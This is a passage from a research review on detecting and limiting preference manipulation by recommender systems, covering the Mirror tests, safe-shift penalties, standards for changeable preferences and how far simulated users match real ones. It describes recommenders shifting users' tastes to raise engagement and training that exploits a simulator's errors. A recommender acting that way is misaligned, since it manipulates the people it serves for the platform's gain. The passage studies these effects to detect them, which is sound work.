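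When the researchers gave the network a choice model with incorrect values of β, its predictions stayed surprisingly close to the oracle's, though larger errors in β made them worse. But the choice model still had the right formula, and real people may not follow a logit model at all. Worse choice models also predicted users' choices less accurately. A platform can measure this accuracy, so it could try several choice models and keep the one that best predicts held-out clicks. This would not help if two models predicted the clicks equally well but implied different preferences.

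### Mirror: asking simulated users about every item

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, started from a different worry. A new algorithm may get more clicks because it identifies people's preferences more accurately, or because it leads them to click on things they didn't originally want. With their framework, Mirror, they try to distinguish these two causes in four stages.

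1. Show each simulated user every item alone, before any recommendations, and record the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are her favourites.
2. Collect training data by letting simple recommenders interact with the users. One follows initial preferences and another pursues clicks, and the researchers mix their logs in different proportions.
3. Train the algorithm under test on this data and let it recommend to the same users.
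4. Compare what they now click on, and what they now prefer, with the first stage.

Two of the measures are the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. The Manipulation Score combines them:

exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0} )

For the ranking under test, F is the share of clicks on favourites and C is the click rate. F₀ and C₀ are the same figures when the same items appear in order of initial preference. A score of 1 means that the ranking neither draws more clicks nor moves any away from favourites. For longer use, Preference Shift compares a user's ranked list of favourites before and after. It ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for entirely different ones.

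Zhu and colleagues define manipulation as any change in a user's preferences that happens while they use the platform and benefits the platform, regardless of anyone's intent. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, this definition can include harmlessly introducing a user to a new hobby.

In the first experiment, users choose between ways to travel. A slow, cheap option scores 0.8 for time and 0.2 for price, and a fast, expensive one scores 0.1 and 0.8. Lower is better, so users prefer the fast option, whose scores total 0.9 rather than 1.0. When users see several options together, though, they choose by regret, the sum of the amounts by which an option loses to each alternative on time or price. With just these two options, the slow one has a regret of 0.7 and the fast one 0.6. A decoy is then added that is worse than the slow option on both counts, at 1.0 and 0.4. The slow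 option's regret stays at 0.7, but the fast one's rises to 1.0 because it loses to the decoy by 0.4 on price. Users now tend to pick the slow option, although their valuation of each option on its own hasn't changed.

SetRank, an algorithm that considers all the items on a slate together, learned to use the decoy effect better than DeepFM, which scores each item separately. When all the training data came from a recommender that exploited this effect, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, but a smaller share of those clicks were on users' favourite items.

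The second experiment used a click model trained on real web search sessions. Each simulated user saw five results, and the algorithms controlled only their order. Half of the training data came from a rule that ordered results by initial preference, and half came from a rule that tried every order and used the one with the most clicks.

| Ordering method | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
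|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Most clicks possible | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Changing only the order of items could raise clicks by 18 per cent, but it would move users far from their favourites. The trained algorithms raised clicks much less, and the differences between them are small. LambdaFM, which like DeepFM scores items separately, has the highest manipulation score of the three trained algorithms but fewer clicks than SetRank. This is because the formula adds its two parts, so a ranking can score highly mainly by moving users away from their favourites, even though the definition of manipulation also requires a gain for the platform.

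### Do the extra clicks come from changed preferences?

Both of these experiments lasted a single round, so they show that people choose differently from different slates, but they don't show any lasting change. The other two ran for longer. In one, users had limited time and viewed up to 20 items from ten topics. Each item used up some of that time, and better items used less. Zhu and colleagues compared two networks, one of which also took account of the user's recent clicks. The network that used recent clicks had a slightly higher click rate, 38.3 per cent against 37.3 per cent, but only 32 per cent of its clicks were on favourites, against 53 per cent for the other network. Its Preference Shift was also higher, at 0.014 against 0.007.

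This gain in clicks could come from changed preferences or from better recommendations that kept users around for longer, because the researchers counted users who had run out of time as not clicking. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but preferences changed very little.

The last experiment used a model of players' behaviour trained on logs from the games company NetEase. It compared two versions of each of three algorithms, one that kept updating the user's click history and one that did not. When the training data came entirely from a recommender optimised for clicks, updating the history led to more clicks, a smaller share of clicks on favourites and a larger Preference Shift for all three algorithms. For BERT4Rec, updating raised clicks from 45.7 to 49.5 per cent, lowered the share on favourites from 69.5 to 61.1 per cent, and raised Preference Shift from 0.756 to 0.769.

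That last difference is tiny compared with the Preference Shift of 0.650 that occurred even under a rule that always ranked by initial preference. Part of this shift may not reflect a change in people's preferences. The NetEase model predicts a player's clicks from her click history, so its predictions will move as the history grows, even if the model is only getting better information about her. Carroll and colleagues deal with the same ambiguity by averaging beliefs over many runs, so that moves in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging can't do this for Preference Shift, because it counts a move in any direction as positive.

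The training data had a clearer effect. In most of the comparisons, algorithms trained on more logs from a click-pursuing recommender became more like it, getting more clicks but fewer of them on favourites. When little of the NetEase data came from such a recommender, the versions that updated the history were no longer more manipulative than the others. A test result therefore applies only to the algorithm as trained on those logs, and a platform that retrains its recommender every day would have to keep testing it.

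### What each test can detect

Mirror can detect the decoy's effect, but the logit model can't. Under the logit formula, the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on the slate, so adding a slow, overpriced option could never move a traveller from the fast option to the slow, cheap one. If the decoy did move her, a test built on that formula would attribute her clicks to a preference for slow, cheap travel. Mirror avoids this mistake because its questions cover one item at a time. The method of Carroll and colleagues could in principle use a choice model that allows for decoys, but somebody would have to suspect the effect and build it in.

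Their method is better suited to slow change. It follows a population's preferences step by step under each policy, and it can show a drift whether or not the platform gains from it. Mirror can also compare people before and after a longer period, but Zhu and colleagues assume a simulated user is available and don't say how to build one that changes as people do. Both tests are for insiders, because Mirror needs the algorithm's raw output and the full set of items, and the forecasts need logs of slates that few outsiders have.

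Several later tests use the same before-and-after idea. *Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulation framework for studying long-term effects on preferences. It models browsing as a random walk, a chain of partly random steps from item to item that the recommender guides, and includes two measures of the resulting drift. The simulated users can respond differently to the same system.

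*SimUSER* (2025) replaces formulas with simulated users run by a language model. In one trial, 50 of them browsed pages containing only action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror tended to rise, mostly after page 20, and ratings of very different genres were generally lower. This matches psychological research on repeated exposure, which is encouraging, though the language model may also have learned to expect the effect from text describing it.

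*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) instead measures how far a recommender responds to users who try to broaden their interests. It instructs some simulated users to try things outside their usual tastes and others to rely on the recommender, which is retrained on the users' behaviour after every round. It then compares the recommendations that the two groups get. It doesn't measure whether the users' interests changed.

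A test can also do without inferred preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests that when preferences can't be observed, a tester should put people who have experienced different policies in the same fixed situation and compare their choices. Carroll and colleagues considered measuring behaviour alone, which would need no choice model, but decided against it because it would lose the distinction between what people choose and what they prefer. Measuring behaviour alone may still be worthwhile for a platform, since it can check a forecast of behaviour against real users. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulated users reliably predicted how new algorithms would perform on YouTube Music. Those algorithms were meant to learn what new subscribers like, and the simulation predicted the service's own performance measures,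 not changes in users' tastes.

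## Which predicted changes in preference count as harmful

If a platform forecasts that a new recommender will make users keener on sport, it still needs a standard for judging that change before deciding whether to release the recommender. Harmful changes are hard to define, so Carroll and colleagues name a few changes that they consider reasonably safe, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far the forecast departs from them. A large departure is a reason to investigate the recommender, but it does not prove harm, because the list of safe shifts leaves out many changes that are harmless or good.

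### Two kinds of safe shift

The simplest standard treats any change from users' initial preferences as unsafe. The researchers themselves call this standard very crude, since people often change their minds for reasons unrelated to a feed.

Their other proposal is the "natural" shift, the way preferences would develop without the recommender's interference. Ideally this would describe a user who could take in everything on the platform and decide for herself what to care about. No such user exists, so the researchers substitute one who uses a random recommender, whose slates reflect the mix of content in the whole catalogue. These slates still influence her, but nobody has selected them for their effect on her. The platform simulates the same users with the new recommender and with the random one, then compares the results.

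### How the distance works

The measure of departure from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ represents her preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents what they would have been under the safe shift. For each item she picks, the formula takes the value she puts on it at that step and subtracts the value she would have put on it under the safe shift. Σ adds up these differences across steps, and E averages over possible futures.

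If the value a reader places on sport stories has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, each sport story she picks adds 0.3 to her distance from her initial preferences. If a random feed would have raised that value to 0.5, the same story adds 0.2 to her distance from the natural shift.

Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure covers only the items she picks, and it can be negative. If her value for politics fell sharply and she never opened another politics story, the fall would add nothing. If her value for sport fell to 0.2 and she still picked a match report because the slate offered little else, that story would contribute 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Positive and negative contributions cancel out, so a total near zero does not show that her preferences stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one.

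### Putting the distance into the training

A platform can use the distances to judge a finished recommender, or it can subtract them from the reward during training. Let E now stand for total engagement, I for the value of the same choices under users' initial preferences, and N for their value under natural preferences. The two distances are then E − I and E − N, and the penalised objective is

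E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. If both are one third, E, I and N count equally, as they did in the experiments. The recommender therefore earns most from items that suit the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have become with a random feed. (One line of the paper's pseudocode adds the distance to the reward, but the text and the derivation subtract it.)

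### The scores

Carroll and colleagues first tested the standard under ideal conditions. They trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users who stood in for real people, and scored them using the exact rules for how those users changed. Long-term training used a discount factor of 0.99. The scores below are averages over 1,000 runs, and the last two columns are differences between the others.

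| Training | Engagement (E) | Value by initial preferences (I) | Value by natural preferences (N) | Sum | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

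Long-term training got the most engagement, but with items that the same users would have valued at almost nothing at the start. It drove users from around 130° on the circle of tastes towards 270°, where they choose most consistently, while a random feed let them drift the other way, towards 80°. Long-term training therefore left users even further from their natural preferences than from their initial ones. Myopic training pushed users in the same direction as long-term training, but much less.

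The distance of −0.93 for penalised long-term training means that the recommended items fitted users' original tastes better than their later ones. The distance would have been zero if nobody's tastes had changed, so the users still drifted.

The penalty cut engagement under long-term training by 30 per cent, to below the level of myopic training without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. Penalised myopic training unexpectedly got more engagement than unpenalised myopic training. The researchers describe the behaviour of penalised myopic systems as somewhat arbitrary, because these systems optimise even the penalised reward myopically.

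### Scoring with a learned model

A real platform would have to score recommenders with a model learned from its logs. The learned model overestimated the sum for unpenalised long-term training, the recommender it was most important to catch, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. For the same recommender, it underestimated the distance from initial preferences by 43 per cent, at 4.30, and the distance from natural preferences by 59 per cent, at 3.53. It slightly underestimated the sum for penalised long-term training, at 14.87 when the true figure was 16.05. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the two recommenders shrank from 9.72 to 5.96.

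The researchers also trained both kinds of long-term recommender entirely on the learned model, as a platform probably would to avoid experimenting on people. The true sums were then 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model estimated 7.17 and 15.15, so it again ranked the penalised recommender higher.

The learned model ranked one pair of the four recommenders in the wrong order. It scored the penalised recommender trained on the learned model itself (15.15) above the one trained on the "real" users (14.87), although the second was actually better. The difference is small and one pair is weak evidence, but this is the error one would expect if training exploits flaws in the model that later does the scoring. A platform could guard against it by using separate models for training and testing.

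A correct ranking helps a platform choose between candidates but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to release. Carroll and colleagues set no threshold for that.

### How much the scores prove

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the same sum that is used to rank the recommenders, so their top scores mainly show that the training worked. The comparison between plain long-term and plain myopic training is more informative, because neither used the sum as its goal. The ranking also does not depend much on weighting the three terms equally. Plain long-term training would beat plain myopic training only if engagement counted more than 2.9 times as much as each of the other two terms, and it would beat penalised long-term training only if engagement counted more than 5.4 times as much.

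Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-term recommender would gain by manipulating preferences. This design is reasonable for checking whether a test can detect manipulation. But none of their recommenders was designed to cause a change that most people would welcome, such as a new hobby, so the experiment provides no estimate of how often the test would raise a false alarm.

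The random recommender is also a questionable stand-in for having no recommender. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people would soon abandon a random feed. The researchers note that a "none of these" option would fix this. The simulation spread content evenly over all tastes, but on a real platform a random slate reflects whatever people upload. If a tenth of all videos promote betting, the preferences counted as "natural" are those of someone whose feed is one-tenth betting.

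Researchers who study algorithmic amplification, the extra exposure an algorithm gives to certain content, also have to choose a baseline. They have compared algorithms with reverse-chronological feeds, other recommenders and not using a platform at all. The chronological comparison isolates the effect of ranking, while the comparison with no platform measures the effect of the whole service, so a recommender could look safe by one of these baselines and harmful by another.

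### Four users

These invented cases show which changes the standard would flag. Each row gives a user's value for one kind of content, and the last two columns show how much each item of that kind adds to the distances when she picks it.

| User and content | At the start | With a random feed | Now | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who takes up politics before an election | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
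| Listener who learns to love jazz | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| User drawn into gambling videos | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gambler who is trying to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The reader would have taken up politics whatever her feed showed. A comparison with her initial preferences would flag the change as suspicious, but the natural standard would not. This works only if the forecast includes the effect of elections, which the model can learn from logs that cover an earlier one. More personal causes are harder to account for. If a reader took up politics because her sister was running for the council, a platform applying the same measure to real users after release would wrongly attribute the change to the feed, because the model would have no data about the sister.

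The jazz listener fails both standards. This does little harm when it only triggers a warning to a human reviewer, who can see that the content is jazz and dismiss the warning. But penalised training has no reviewer. With equal weights, a jazz track scores 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.0, while a pop song that she has always valued at 0.5, and would still value at 0.5 with a random feed, scores 1.5. The recommender will therefore keep playing pop to someone who now prefers jazz. Carroll and colleagues say that they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and they combine several standards partly to hedge against this. Combining standards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the recommender still scores highest when a user's present tastes match her old ones and a single item can satisfy both.

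The user drawn into gambling videos has the same numbers as the jazz listener. In her case, the penalty limits the gambling videos, as most people would want. However, if the catalogue had so many gambling videos that a random feed would also have raised her value to 0.7, the distance from the natural shift would be zero.

The standard does worst with the gambler who is trying to stop. A gambling video scores 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9, while a cookery video, which she steadily values at 0.5, scores 1.5. A recommender that used only her present preferences would show her the cookery video. The penalised recommender shows her gambling because it is also rewarded for satisfying the preferences she is trying to give up.

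### Whose preferences should judge

Three of the four researchers who proposed safe shifts later took up the general problem of how to judge a system that can change the people it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to do this. In the paper, each state of mind a person might have comes with its own reward function, a rule that assigns a value to everything the system might do. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

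In one example, the right policy depends on which of a user's preferences are used to evaluate it. A system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob currently values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone yields 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each step is scored using his preferences at that step, −300 if all three are scored using his original preferences, and 300 if all three are scored using his preferences as a conspiracy theorist.

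Two other examples make the choice harder. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one, and an assistant could push him into becoming one. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her into exercise, but she will want such nudges once she has exercised. The table shows what the best policy would do under each of the eight standards.

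| Standard | Who judges | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him | Nudges her |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Natural | The person as she would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
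| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how she changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous | Every version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

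Long-term training on engagement roughly follows the real-time standard, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. The penalised objective from 2022 mixes the real-time, initial and natural standards. It would protect Bob, because three steps of conspiracies would score −500 (100 − 300 − 300), while leaving him alone would score 90.

The initial and natural standards both have flaws that the 2022 experiments could not reveal. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the initial standard rewards the system for keeping him one and for pulling him back if he starts to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Under the natural standard, a system gets no credit for helping people improve more than they would have alone. The natural standard also allows some harmful influence. Derek would still want to be a poet without the assistant,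 so by this standard the assistant should push him to become one, even though he will hate that life.

A defender of the real-time standard could answer that if Bob's numbers are right, he is better off converted. The 2024 paper objects that this argument requires adding up values over time and comparing the ratings of different versions of Bob on a single scale, and philosophers dispute both steps. Each version of Bob could also vote strategically, exaggerating his ratings to make his view prevail. The original Bob could rate conspiracies at −10,000, and the converted Bob could raise his own rating in response, without end.

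Bob and Diana also have identical numbers, as the jazz listener and the new gambler do. A formula that uses only those numbers will therefore give the same answer for both, even if we think the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. One could object that the description should include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant facts from people. A modest remedy for recommenders could be to vary the test's limit by type of content, with a stricter limit on shifts towards gambling than towards jazz. Somebody at the platform would then have to decide which interests need the stricter limit.

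### Requiring every version to agree

The unambiguous standard comes from the 2024 paper. A policy passes only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The designers then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on for some versions without being worse for others. This rule lets the system change people, provided that no version of them objects. The drawback is that often only doing nothing passes, as in all three examples in the table. The researchers suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

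According to the 2024 paper, philosophers have had a similar debate about nudges, which steer people's decisions without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation, and proposes requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge. A nudge that turned someone into an enthusiastic gambler would pass Paul and Sunstein's test, but probably not Pettigrew's.

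Pettigrew has also proposed that a person facing a choice that will change her should weigh the values of her past, present and future selves against one another. The penalised objective is a crude version of this idea, with three equal weights. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's approach a significant advance, though they report that Paul was not convinced. They also see no clear way to choose the weights when a system makes many decisions in a row.

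### What people want to want

The jazz listener may have hoped to like jazz before she could enjoy any of it, but her value of 0.1 for a jazz track does not reflect that hope. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, therefore argue that the reasoning behind the safe-shift standard is promising but its execution is lacking. They think that only a user's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, can separate a welcome shift from an unwelcome one. A film can be a guilty pleasure, for example, which someone enjoys but wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept mushroom recipes from him would respect his preferences but frustrate his meta-preference.

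People may also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences, and distinguish permissible changes from manipulation. A listener might be glad to come to like jazz through a friend's advice or her own exploring, but resent a company steering her toward it to sell concert tickets.

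With this information a platform could handle all four users in the earlier table. The listener wants to like jazz and the fourth user wants to stop liking gambling, so a recommender should help with both changes. But this information is hard to get. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. The first suggestion requires an accurate forecast for one person and one item, which is much harder than forecasting how a population will drift. Platforms could do the second now, but only for users who answer.

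In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues agree that stating meta-preferences explicitly might help define legitimate influence, since their formalism can express them only indirectly. But meta-preferences can change too, so they do not settle who should judge. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her approval. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them. A platform could reduce the risk by asking users, before they try a new recommender, what they would like to become interested in, and then judging later changes by their answers. Even then, their earlier feeds may have influenced those answers.

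## How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Whichever standard a platform uses to judge a predicted change in preferences, the prediction comes from simulated users. These users need to make the choices real people would make, and their preferences need to change as real people's would. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender research, includes both in a simulator's fidelity, which depends on whether the simulator matches real distributions of behaviour and real causal responses. Researchers have tested how simulated users choose far more than how their preferences change.

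### Where a simulated user's reactions come from

The simplest simulated users follow rules written by researchers. With toolkits such as RecSim and its successor RecSim NG, researchers specify what users like, how they choose and whether their tastes change. Often the tastes stay fixed. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026), each user picks one of 30 recommended items completely at random, and the rating is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4. Some of the recommenders still come to favour popular items more, because they retrain on the new ratings. In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026), each user has genre preferences taken from real datasets and can switch to another recommender if the first one serves her badly.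 Neither simulation was meant to detect a shift in users' preferences, and neither could have done so.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule for how simulated users' tastes change, so their test could show how a recommender would use such changes, but not whether real people's tastes change that way. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) defends this use of simulation because it lets researchers create conditions that differ in one chosen respect, which real platforms rarely allow.

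Models learned from logs, like the network that Carroll and colleagues trained, simulate reactions based on what people did after seeing particular items. Testing on such a model can reveal an influence that nobody suspected, if the logs contain it and the assumed choice model does not hide it. A coincidence in the logs may also look like an influence. If a feed showed sport mainly to people whose interest in sport was already growing, the feed will look more persuasive in the logs than it was.

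The newest simulated users are language models playing a persona. *SimUSER* builds each persona from the films a real user rated. A model infers five possible descriptions of that user, each with an age, occupation and personality, and the program keeps the one that best distinguishes the user's films from other people's. The program then shows the model this description, a record of what the user has watched, and four films at a time. The model picks films, rates them, and continues or leaves, and the program adds these responses to the record.

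Any change in this user's tastes comes from how a language model continues a text about someone who has watched those films. The model has learned from a great deal of writing about people, so it may produce a reaction the researchers never considered, or it may only repeat a finding from its training text.

The designers of a simulation also decide part of how its users react. Language models tend to be too positive, so *SimUSER* tells the model how picky each user should be. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each user has a base profile that keeps her close to her real history and a second profile that changes during the simulation. How far her tastes can drift therefore depends partly on the design. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model users give realistic short-term responses but don't capture fatigue,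 mood and shifting preferences. To address this, they define three hidden states for each user that change over time. Removing such a component and rerunning the test would show how much of a predicted drift depends on it.

### Matching language models to real choices

*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to imitate people's recorded choices. Each example contained a person's profile and history, a list of items and the one she picked. Language models wrote several possible explanations for her decision, each ending in a predicted choice. The researchers favoured examples that were much harder for a weak model than for a strong one, and discarded those where no explanation led to the real choice. They then trained the small models on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

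In the evaluation, each simulated user picked one of five items, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Only the news dataset, MIND, contained lists that people had really seen. For the other seven, which covered films, books, games and other products, the researchers made each list by adding a mix of random and similar items to a real choice.

| Simulated user | News, real lists | Seven other datasets, constructed lists |
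|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained for the task | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on real choices | 34.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 34.8% | 47.7% |

Training on real choices clearly helped. But the constructed lists probably overstate the models' accuracy, because a random item is easy to rule out, whereas a recommender has already chosen every item on a real list to suit the user. The trained Llama model's accuracy on constructed lists also varied by subject, at 86.9 per cent for books and 34.7 per cent for mobile apps. Nobody knows the maximum possible score, since a person who saw the same list twice might choose differently. Stronger models generally did better, so newer ones may improve on these figures.

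Discarding the examples that no explanation could account for removes accidental clicks. It could also remove out-of-character choices, some of which may be the first signs of a change in taste. A simulated user trained on the remaining examples could become better at predicting ordinary choices but worse at predicting changes in taste.

### Where simulated and real users differ

Users simulated by language models do reasonably well at recognising what a person likes. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, which also simulates users' daily schedules, moods and budgets. When given equal numbers of films that a real person had rated and films that person had not, its simulated users told the two apart with 82 per cent accuracy.

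Predicting exactly what someone will do next is much harder. In *AlignUSER* (2026), three general-purpose models and three earlier simulators, including *SimUSER*, predicted the right action only 8 to 24 per cent of the time. Removing the persona made little difference to the general-purpose models. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 21.5 per cent with it and 22.1 per cent without it. A detailed persona can make a simulated user seem more convincing without making it behave more like the real person.

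Simulated users' ratings can also be a misleading measure of how good a recommender is. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, changed one line in the descriptions of inactive users to make them very active. This should have affected how long they browsed but not what they liked. On film lists where half the items were good matches, average satisfaction in the simulator Agent4Rec rose from 3.18 to 7.44. When only a tenth were good matches, it rose from 3.06 to 6.51. Active users with mostly unsuitable films reported about twice the satisfaction of inactive users with better lists. In the real film data, by contrast, people who rated more films tended to give lower ratings.

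Kim and colleagues reduced the problem with another hand-written rule, which compares each page with the simulated user's past standards and makes her leave after two poor pages in a row.

The order of items can distort results too. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some simulated users may score well by following the order of a list rather than by recognising what interests them. Real people also favour items near the top, so simulated users should do so to the same degree.

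Studies of simulated customers for AI assistants suggest further weaknesses, though their tasks differ from browsing a feed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that common simulators fix a customer's willingness in advance, so the customer cannot decline the goal. Wei and colleagues likewise leave out people who choose nothing, for lack of public data.

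A simulation in which nobody leaves can overstate how much reward a recommender gains from manipulating its users. Real users might have closed the app while Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender was showing them posts they disliked.

### What verifiable simulation requires

In 2021, *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argued that recommender simulations used such varied methods, and reported them so incompletely, that their results were hard to interpret or repeat. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, propose a way to make language-model users easier to audit. Their framework has seven components:

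- a persona that people can inspect and edit;
- a contract that states the task and its constraints;
- matched runs in which a person and a simulated user do the same task;
- a trace of the inputs, actions, stated reasons and model versions;
- checks for fidelity, credibility and fairness;
- feedback that identifies where something went wrong;
- revisions to the persona or contract in response.

If a simulated reader becomes keener on sport, the trace might show that her persona already described her as easily influenced. The stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason for a choice that had another cause. Ma and colleagues designed the framework for a half-day tutorial and do not report that it makes forecasts more accurate. They regard a single comparison between a person and a simulated user as a way to diagnose problems, not as statistical validation.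 A mismatch might result from a vague persona, random variation in the model or the way the person played the role.

### Nobody can observe preferences directly

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated people, so they could compare its forecasts with true preferences. A platform can't observe its users' true preferences, but it can check what its forecast implies about their behaviour, such as how many readers will pick sport from a particular slate after a month with the new feed. This check would miss errors in the inferred preferences and the choice model that cancel each other out. In the simulations, though, moderate errors did little damage if the choice model had the right formula.

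Some decisions only require predicting how users will behave. A platform that wants to know whether its feed will lead people to watch more gambling videos doesn't need to know the hidden value they put on gambling. It could detect changes that don't affect clicks only by asking people.

### New policies go beyond the logs

Forecasts learned from logs are least reliable for policies unlike those used before, which are also the ones a platform most needs to forecast. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that histories cover only some of the possible situations and behaviour, and that their simulated daily lives may miss rare events and sudden changes in preferences.

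Language models may help simulate users in situations that a platform's logs don't cover, because their training text describes people in many such situations. However, the modest scores on real news lists give little reason to rely on that knowledge where there are no logs to correct it.

A better reply is to collect the missing data gradually. The platform can give the new policy to a small group for a short time, compare the results with the forecast, retrain the simulator and then extend the trial. It can also track how far the simulated histories differ from any in the logs, and stop relying on the forecast when they differ too much. But some people will then experience the policy before the platform has a good forecast of its effects.

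### Training can exploit a simulator's mistakes

A recommender trained on simulated users learns whatever earns the most reward from them, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If active simulated users keep browsing however bad the recommendations are, rewarding the recommender for page views will do little to improve them. This may explain the gap Carroll and colleagues found between estimated and true scores.

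A simulator's quality affects how useful its choices are for training recommenders. Wei and colleagues added simulated choices to the training data of several recommenders and measured how often the items people actually chose appeared in the top five recommendations. For one recommender, trained on data from the games shop Steam, choices from an untrained language model reduced this share from 5.2 to 4.6 per cent, while choices from the trained model raised it to 5.6 per cent. The test used a single round of feedback, which gives a recommender less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors than prolonged training would.

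*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to avoid most of the problem. Developers test a training method in the simulator and, if it works, use it with real logs to train the recommender they will release. That recommender can't adapt to the simulator's errors, although the developers might still choose a method that benefits from those errors. More fundamentally, the paper notes that a good simulator may need as complex a model of users as the recommender itself.

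An accurate simulator carries a different risk, because anyone who can predict how recommendations will change people can use the predictions to plan those changes. The ethics statement in *SimUSER* warns that simulated users could help someone influence people's preferences without their consent.

### Slow effects and effects between people

Most simulated sessions are short, while real preferences may change over years. Many simulated users also never interact with one another, but a real post can affect people who never saw it if their friends discuss it.

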